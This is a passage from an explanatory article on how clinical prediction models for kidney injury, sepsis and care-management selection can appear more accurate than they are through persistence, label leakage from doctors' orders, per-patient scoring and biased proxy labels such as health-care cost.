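| No change | 96% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The model | 95% | 0.94 | 0.73 | 15 |

Among all 1,000 people, the two forecasts look almost equally good, and the useless no-change forecast has the higher accuracy. Among the 800 who are not yet below the threshold, the model is clearly better. A published AUROC of 0.94 would look excellent to a reader who didn't know that the no-change forecast scores 0.93. Studies can avoid this problem by leaving out people who already meet the definition, so that a model gets no credit for predicting that they will still meet it.

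Ranking people by today's eGFR is a harder baseline to beat. Someone with an eGFR of 62 is much more likely to fall below 60 within a year than someone at 95. It is fair for a model to use today's eGFR because it does help predict the future, but a doctor can get the same information by reading the test result. A complicated model is worth installing only if it predicts better than this ranking.

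Gaps in the data can make a forecast look even better. Suppose a hospital measures a patient's creatinine on Monday and Wednesday, and the dataset has one row per day. Software often fills Tuesday's gap with Monday's value. A model that predicts Tuesday's label on Monday can then be right by repeating Monday's value, because Tuesday's label is based on a copy of it. Hagmann and colleagues warned about this in connection with sepsis. Comparing the model with the no-change forecast reveals the problem, since that forecast will also score close to perfectly on the copied days. A more direct remedy is to score the model only on days with a new measurement.

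### Acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a better target for forecasting because its definition requires a change. *A Leakage-Aware Multimodal Evaluation Framework for Early Intraoperative Acute Kidney Injury Prediction* (2026) applies the rule to surgical patients. It compares the last creatinine before the operation with the highest one in the following week:

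label = yes if after ≥ 1.5 × before, or if after − before ≥ 0.3 mg/dl

Forecasting no change means predicting that no patient will develop a kidney injury, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Persistence can still inflate a score if the test includes days when the patient already has the injury, but not if it counts only new injuries.

The earlier creatinine value is still part of the rule. A patient who starts at 0.6 mg/dl needs a 50% rise to get the label, one who starts at 1.0 needs 30%, and one who starts at 2.0 needs only 15%. An ordinary fluctuation is therefore more likely to count as an injury in someone whose creatinine is already high. Damaged kidneys are also more vulnerable to injury, so a model that relies on the starting value learns both a real medical risk and an effect of how the label is defined.

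Tomašev and colleagues published the best-known model for this task in 2019, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, the model reached an AUROC of 0.934 for injuries within 24 hours and 0.914 for those within 72 hours. It predicted 90.2% of the injuries that led to dialysis, but only 55.8% of all injuries.

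In a later study, *Developing machine learning‐driven acute kidney injury predictive models using non‐standard EMRs*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without creatinine because they wanted a tool for hospitals that seldom measure it. Comparing the two shows how much creatinine contributes. They used 561,137 admissions to 15 Chinese hospitals, 45,610 of which involved an acute kidney injury, and kept four of the hospitals for testing.

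| Time before diagnosis | AUROC with creatinine | AUROC without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.925 | 0.878 | 0.047 |
| 48 hours | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.044 |
| 72 hours | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.030 |

These differences are larger than any of the averages in Sharma's benchmark, but most of the score remains without creatinine. The differences may understate creatinine's importance, because other blood tests that change when the kidneys fail, such as potassium, can partly replace it.

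The difference is smallest at 72 hours, as one would expect if part of it comes from injuries that have already begun. For example, a patient whose creatinine was 0.8 mg/dl at its lowest will get the diagnosis on reaching 1.1. If the last value the model receives is 1.0, two thirds of the required rise has already happened. The no-change forecast would still predict no injury, but ranking patients by how far their creatinine has risen above its lowest value so far would put this patient near the top. None of the 12 models Guo and colleagues built is a simple baseline of this kind, so it is unclear how much the other inputs add to what a doctor could see by comparing two creatinine results.

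Whether the extra 0.047 is inflation depends on where the model will be used. In a hospital that measures creatinine every day, the early rise is a legitimate warning, and 0.925 is the relevant score. Recent creatinine results are often missing in the hospitals that Guo and colleagues had in mind, so the relevant score there is the one without creatinine.

Even that score may be too high for those hospitals. The label requires at least two creatinine tests, so Guo and colleagues had to exclude nearly 2.5 million admissions that had fewer. They designed the version without creatinine for these patients, but nobody knows how well it works for them.

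The study design may also have made the task easier. The inputs stop one to three days before diagnosis for patients with an injury, but one to three days before discharge for the others, when most people have largely recovered. A doctor using the model would need it to distinguish between patients who are all still ill. The inputs also include a summary of other illnesses taken from discharge diagnoses, which nobody has written yet when the prediction is made. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, note that minor leaks of this kind may do little harm. The effect may be small here, since many of those illnesses will have been known at admission. Another input, the number of tests a patient has had, partly reflects how worried the doctors were.

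The label itself uses information from the future. Guo and colleagues defined a patient's normal creatinine level as the lowest value of the whole hospital stay, which no one can know until the stay is over. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, a 2026 study in intensive care, used the same definition for its historical data because values from before admission were often missing. The model's AUROC stayed above 0.82 with other ways of setting the normal level, which suggests that the result need not depend on this choice.

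### Scores that rise as the diagnosis approaches

The time between a forecast and the diagnosis can affect measured performance more than the type of model does. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) followed patients at three hospitals and made a new prediction every 12 hours. At the hospital where they developed the models, one model's AUROC rose from 0.806 three days before the injury to 0.958 at its onset. At an American hospital, it rose from 0.732 to 0.981. The researchers call this steady improvement "clinical faithfulness" and treat it as a reason to trust the model.

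Any model that receives creatinine should score higher as the value approaches the threshold, whether or not it has learned anything else. The steady rise is still reassuring, because the scores of some of the study's other models fluctuated. If the inputs at onset include the result that establishes the diagnosis, the score at onset measures how well the model recognizes existing injury. The models that Lee and colleagues trained to predict injury 72 hours ahead are a better test of prediction. At the American hospital, the three deep-learning models scored between 0.956 and 0.963 at onset, but between 0.599 and 0.713 when predicting 72 hours ahead.

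A prediction shortly before the diagnosis can still be useful, because creatinine is a late sign of kidney injury. *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) explains that creatinine usually stays within the normal range until the kidneys have lost more than half of their filtering capacity. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that serious damage begins about 48 hours before the diagnosis. A model that forecasts the label a day ahead may therefore be detecting an injury that is already under way, but the doctor can still act sooner. Even a perfect score would only show that the model predicts the rise in creatinine, which comes after the damage.

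In some newer studies, the model predicts the change itself. *Development of a neural network model for early detection of creatinine change*, a 2025 study of critically ill children, predicts how much creatinine will change over the next 24 hours. About one in 14 of its alerts for a rise of at least 50% was correct. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, from 2026, uses kidney tests from the emergency department as inputs but counts only new or worsening injuries as outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 for injuries of any severity and 0.87 to 0.88 for severe ones, so a model can perform well even when existing injuries aren't counted.

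*OmniTFT*, also from 2026, comes closest to what Hagmann and colleagues suggested, which was to forecast the measurement and let ordinary software apply the definition. It forecasts creatinine over the next 24 hours and passes the forecast to a second model that estimates the risk of kidney injury. For new injuries of at least moderate severity, the AUROC was 0.693 with 24 hours of real measurements and 0.763 with the forecast added. Both figures are uncertain because only 45 of the 4,685 hospital stays involved such an injury. They are also well below the 0.9 or more that Tomašev and Guo reported, although the patients and the severity of the injuries differed too. The forecast is a fair input even though creatinine defines the label, because the model computes it only from measurements the hospital already has.

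## The Epic Sepsis Model and inputs that record doctors' suspicion

Creatinine is a measurement of the patient, even when it also defines the disease, but some other inputs in hospital records mainly reflect what doctors think. An order for antibiotics, for example, usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. A model that receives the order can correctly raise the patient's risk score without helping that doctor.

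The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction models in medicine, had this problem. Hundreds of hospitals use it for early warning of sepsis. Its maker, the American company Epic Systems, sells record-keeping software that serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Epic has released two versions of the model.

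### How version 1 works

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The penalty keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. Epic developed the model with data from three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the model's inputs as demographic details, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) points out that the medications include antibiotics. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an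 alert.

The weights are proprietary, but an invented one shows how an antibiotic order could affect the score. If the order had a weight of 1.5, it would multiply the odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A patient's score would rise from 2 to about 8 and trigger an alert, even though the patient's condition had not changed.

Epic's training label also depended on doctors' decisions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is a poor target for a tool meant to find the cases they overlook.

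### How an order can count twice

Antibiotics also appear in common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires organ failure and a suspected infection. Medical records don't list suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from what doctors order. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counts an infection as suspected if a patient had a culture (an attempt to grow microbes from blood or another body fluid) and at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose had to be given no more than 72 hours before or 24 hours after the culture was ordered. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also combines cultures and antibiotics with organ failure in its surveillance definition.

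An antibiotic order is therefore both a sign of a doctor's suspicion and, under these definitions, part of the labelling rule. The overlap is only partial, because many patients take antibiotics for infections that never become sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, although the order, unlike the ventilator in the COVID-19 example, is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. The problem is that the doctor already suspects sepsis by then.

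### Early evidence that the alerts came late

Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, tested version 1 of the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. With sepsis defined by diagnosis codes, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test. Lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. Part of the delay may be because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

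In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a larger validation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

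Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold does reduce false positives, but it also delays the alert, and it cannot improve the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues examined version 1 of the model in 60,507 admissions in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023). At thresholds of 8 to 10, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the threshold, according to EHRIntelligence.

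According to the University of Michigan's account of the 2021 study, the researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues, at the same university, say the cut-off was the onset of sepsis, which usually comes after the intervention. If they are right, the 0.63 still credited the model with many predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

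Kamran and colleagues measured how much difference that credit made. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) met either the CDC's definition of sepsis or one from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. They treated four kinds of order as signs that doctors had recognised possible sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture and a lactate test. They assigned each stay the highest score the model had given it before the cut-off, because one high score is enough to trigger an alert.

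| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes predictions made when the patient already had sepsis, so it measures recognition rather than forecasting. The second row shows the usual evaluation for such a model, but it still overstates the model's performance, because at least one of the four orders preceded the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The first order was a lactate test in 47.1% of cases, antibiotics in 23.7% and a blood culture in 20.0%. Kamran and colleagues suggest that orders may precede the criteria especially often in the United States, where a Medicare quality measure encourages hospitals to treat early.

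The 5% in the last row is about the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so the alerts there did no better than picking patients at random. A simple rule that flagged every patient with one of the four orders would have caught 84.8% of the sepsis cases before they met the criteria, compared with the model's 38% in the second row. The rule would also have raised many false alarms, and doctors would have learned nothing new from it because they had just placed the orders themselves.

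The AUROC was also low with a less strict cut-off. When Kamran and colleagues counted all predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including those that followed a lactate test or culture, it was only 0.55. This cut-off includes alerts that follow a lactate test but might still lead a doctor to give antibiotics sooner. With a cut-off at the first lactate or culture order, the AUROC was 0.49.

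### Less data, or less help from doctors?

A more serious objection is that any model will do worse early in a stay, when it has less information. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 might therefore reflect missing data rather than a dependence on doctors' suspicion.

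Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. The amount of data therefore explains some of the gap but not all of it. The check is imperfect because the number of orders also reflects doctors' suspicion.

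They also built a comparison model, another penalised logistic regression, that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and information from past visits, but not doctors' orders.

| Model | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before any sign of treatment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

On a simple reading, 0.09 of Epic's fall came from having to predict earlier and 0.06 from losing the doctors' orders. This split is rough because the two models differed in more than their use of orders, but it suggests that more than half of the fall would have happened even if Epic's model had not used them. Kamran and colleagues attribute the fall to both causes.

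The number of scores per stay also affects these results, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours and went home after 268, while the other patients stayed for 86. If the scores were pure noise, drawn afresh each time, a stay with 268 hours of scores would have a higher maximum than one with 86 hours about 76% of the time, but a stay with five hours of scores would do so only about 5% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be much smaller, but it would still raise the 0.87 and lower the 0.62, and probably lower the 0.47 as well. This may explain how a model can score below 0.5, and why the comparison model also fell almost to chance.

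The study therefore indicates that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors no useful warning before they acted. The model's earlier performance probably depended on the doctors' orders, but this is less certain. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says only that the team suspects it.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic started work on version 2 in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic trained the new model on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision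 trees that each correct errors left by the previous ones.

Both versions are still in use. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 of the model at four US health systems that had just adopted it and had each tuned it on local records. The data cover 227,091 visits by emergency and hospital patients, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The researchers scored the model first on predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then on predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

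| Health system | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before recognition | Positive predictive value | Predictions per patient (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 93 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 83 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 11 |

Moving the cut-off to the first order lowered version 2's performance by at most 0.03, even at Michigan, where version 1 had fallen to 0.47. Version 2's correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system.

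The alerts were still often wrong. The predictive values in the table are for predictions made before the criteria were met, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. They imply about three to seven false alarms for every correct one. Clinicians would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin in the next 12 hours.

The study also left out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria before then. That removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, the most at Michigan. A hospital that installs the model will get no reliable warning for such patients.

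Live use can also inflate the model's measured performance, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help give the patient the Sepsis-3 label. Wong and colleagues consider this unlikely to have had much effect, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four systems. Two studies in which clinicians did not see the scores provide a better check.

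### Three definitions of sepsis

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of these silent tests, run at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The test also used version 2, trained on about 250,000 earlier visits to the same hospitals, and covered 198,494 visits in 2024. The model's AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 is within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so a high score does not depend on alerts influencing the labels.

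Dutta and colleagues also scored the model against the CDC and Medicare definitions, then repeated the analysis using only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics.

| Definition | What sets the time of onset | AUROC | Effect of removing predictions after these orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 0.89 | No fall |
| CDC surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 0.85 | No fall |
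| Medicare quality measure | Signs of inflammation with organ failure | 0.94 | Small fall |

The Sepsis-3 result is less reassuring because onset is defined as the time of the first qualifying culture or antibiotics, and the main analysis already ignores everything after onset. Removing the predictions that followed those orders therefore removes very little from the sepsis cases. Much the same is true of the CDC definition. The Medicare definition is more informative because its onset does not depend on doctors' orders. Under that definition, the AUROC fell only slightly.

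The largest change came when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate test was ordered. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second measure summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score the share of patients who have sepsis, so the measure rises when sepsis is more common in the test group, even if the model is no better.

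The two measures probably moved in opposite directions because the patient group changed. If the analysis kept mainly visits that included a lactate test, it removed many patients who were obviously not septic, and the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank. The model's results for patients admitted through the emergency department fit this explanation. About 10% of them had sepsis, and the AUROC was also 0.75 without a cut-off at lactate. Wong and colleagues kept patients with sepsis in the analysis whether or not they had a lactate order, and a cut-off at lactate lowered their AUROC by at most 0.02.

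So the fall to 0.75 does not show whether version 2 depends on lactate orders. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not significantly degrade under any of the three definitions. That is a fair summary of the results for cultures and antibiotics, but it leaves out the lactate result.

### One score per patient, or one per prediction

The studies so far mostly reduce each stay to its highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that this method inflates measured performance. They ran version 2 of the model silently during 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston, without tuning it on local data, and evaluated it in two ways.

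The first analysis used each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. In the second, Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of the stay, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and averaged the hourly results. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

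The first method ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. It also makes the model look better when stays are short, because the model has few chances to raise a false alarm. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, so using each patient's highest score could make the model look worse. The results from the four health systems fit this explanation. The AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.92 as the median number of predictions per patient falls from 93 to 11. This pattern proves little by itself, because there are only four systems and they also differ in how many cases begin in the emergency department.

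The figure of 0.62 is unusually low for an evaluation of individual predictions. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 when they asked whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues used an untuned model, which may explain some of the difference. Their hourly method is probably also harder because it compares patients at the same hour of their stay. About 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so when all the predictions are pooled, a model does better just by scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days.

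Many hospitals silence further alerts for a few hours after the first, to avoid overwhelming staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later, more useful alerts.

### What changed between the versions

Version 2's inputs may still reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Epic reduced the role of antibiotic orders, but Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among the inputs. Laboratory results can also reflect suspicion, because a result exists only if someone ordered the test. Version 2 handles missing values without filling them in, so it could in principle learn from the mere presence of a result. The evidence therefore does not prove that removing doctors' orders from the inputs fixed the model.

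The 0.47 in one study and the 0.80 in the other are not directly comparable, although both come from Michigan. Kamran and colleagues studied hospital stays with a median length of 91 hours. The later Michigan data include emergency patients who went home, and the median visit lasted less than a day. The two studies also used different definitions of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. Version 2 did better in every system, both before the criteria were met and before clinicians recognized sepsis, and differences between patients cannot explain its advantage. But version 1's highest AUROC was above version 2's at Michigan, so the hospital can matter as much as the version.

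Several explanations for the improvement remain. Trees can represent combinations of inputs that a logistic regression misses. Version 2 also had an advantage because it learned from Sepsis-3 labels, the standard Wong and colleagues used to test both versions, while version 1 learned from billing codes. Local tuning may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the untuned model near Boston reached 0.86 on the same kind of measure.

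An ablation could separate these effects. Epic or a hospital could train version 2 twice on the same patients and labels, once with every input that reflects a clinician's decision and once without those inputs, and evaluate both models on predictions made before the first order. The closest existing test is the comparison model in Kamran and colleagues' study, which concerns version 1.

### The patients doctors miss

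Even a perfect ablation would leave out the patients who would benefit most from a warning. Sepsis-3 requires both a culture and antibiotics for the label, so if a patient had sepsis that no doctor recognised or treated, the test would count a correct alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study contains no such cases. A review of full records by doctors, or a survey of doctors' opinions like the one in Mannheim, could identify some of these patients, provided the doctors don't also overlook the sepsis.

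The time of the first order is also only an approximation of when a doctor began to suspect sepsis. Scoring predictions made before that order is too generous to the model if the doctor suspected sepsis well before ordering anything, and too strict if the doctor ordered lactate as a routine precaution.

There is little evidence on whether the alerts help patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and others that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert came into use. But that study compared periods before and after the alert was introduced and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert made staff record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no more patients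 survived.

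## Health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

Epic trained its first sepsis model on billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for and only indirectly indicate who was ill. Another widely used commercial algorithm had a label even further from illness, the amount of money spent on a patient's care. Because the label was itself a proxy, the score could mislead even if no input helped to define the label.

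US health systems use algorithms of this kind to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, cite industry estimates that such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. They studied one of the largest of these tools, as used at an academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, scores and training objective, as well as the patients' health records. They did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum responded to the study.

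### Same score, different health

The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not receive the patient's race. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

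Obermeyer and colleagues followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured, from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y* whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal health-care costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found it accurate and fair.

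When *Y* was the number of active chronic conditions, the equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score, according to laboratory results and vital signs.

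### How a model can be right about cost and wrong about need

Black patients in the study had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients on average, but spending on them was only 12% higher. Among people with the same number of conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

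Suppose each condition leads to $2,500 of spending for people who can easily see a doctor and $2,000 for people who cannot. Someone with four conditions in the first group and someone with five in the second will each cost $10,000. Past claims reflect how much care each person tends to get, so a good model predicts $10,000 for both. Its cost predictions are exactly right, but it ranks the sicker person no higher than the other.

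No input in this example defines the label, because last year's spending is not part of next year's. Ablation would therefore not expose the problem as it exposed the questionnaire answers in the autism data. Removing race would not fix it either, because the real algorithm never used race as an input. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others, as saying that a model aimed at a biased proxy "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include".

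Withholding past spending from the model can correct the ranking. Suppose the model in the example sees only the number of conditions, and the two groups are the same size and equally ill. It will learn the average of $2,250 per condition and predict $9,000 for the first person and $11,250 for the second, which is the right order. But both cost predictions are now wrong, and the model appears to favour the second group. A developer who judges models by how well they predict cost would put past spending back. In practice, withholding it would correct the ranking less fully, because real diagnoses also depend on access to doctors.

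Only a second outcome can show which version is better. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) makes this kind of comparison with data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It tests how well simple and complex models trained on future cost predict whether patients will have at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

### Three labels for the same patients

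Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then used each model to score patients kept out of training, took the 3% with the highest scores, and measured that group's share of each outcome.

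| Label in training | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues consider all three reasonably good at predicting all the outcomes, which is why cost had seemed an acceptable choice. But the patients the cost model selected had 29% fewer chronic conditions than those selected by the model trained on chronic conditions. The second group also had nearly twice the share of Black patients, although both models used the same inputs and training method.

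In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, correcting the bias produced a larger increase, raising the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Morse also reported this result in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The swaps used the conditions that patients actually had that year, which no model could know in advance, and they never let in a sicker White patient from below the threshold. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

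### When cost is the right target

An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know next year's costs, so for that purpose cost is the outcome of interest and not a proxy. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) extends this to developers who want to reduce total spending. It suggests that they could keep cost as the label and build fairness into the training objective, but that developers who care most about patients' health needs should choose another outcome.

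Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because care management is partly meant to save money. But they say these programmes don't reduce every kind of spending. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that wants to save money should therefore care more about avoidable cost. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of it, compared with 18.7% for those selected by the total-cost model, and more of them were Black. So total cost was not the best of the three labels even for an insurer that only wanted to save money, although a nurse could not have prevented every hospital stay that counts as avoidable.

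According to Morse, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading, because hospitals also rely on other information, most importantly the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model does predict cost well, but checking it against cost could not reveal the bias. The study's data also allow a test of whether doctors corrected that bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation, choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have produced 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected little of the bias at this hospital, though enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulation left out.

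### Every replacement is also a proxy

The number of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, and a patient gets a code only after seeing someone who records it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A programme that replaced cost with diagnoses could still overlook people who rarely see a doctor.

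This objection does not justify using cost to measure illness. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health at a given score was larger than 26%. But they had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where staff also record diagnoses, so the diagnoses could instead overstate the gap. Laboratory results such as blood-sugar readings do not depend on how someone coded the visit, and they agreed with the diagnoses, though they are missing for anyone who never had the test.

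A second outcome is thus most useful when its errors have different causes from the label's errors. Scoring the conditions model on conditions, as the table above does, cannot provide this check because it gives that model the same advantage the cost model had when its makers judged it by cost.

Need is itself a stand-in for benefit. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes a programme meant to find the patients who will benefit most. Its designers assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and then measure need by cost. Counting conditions instead changes only how need is measured. Someone with five stable, well-treated conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two that are out of control. Measuring benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning places at random.

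### What the developer changed

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

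Part of that improvement comes from how the teams measured it, because the new index included health and they judged it by chronic conditions. The improvement was also found in an experiment that did not change who received care. The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration that aimed to put a better measure of health into a future version of the product, but does not report that this version was released.

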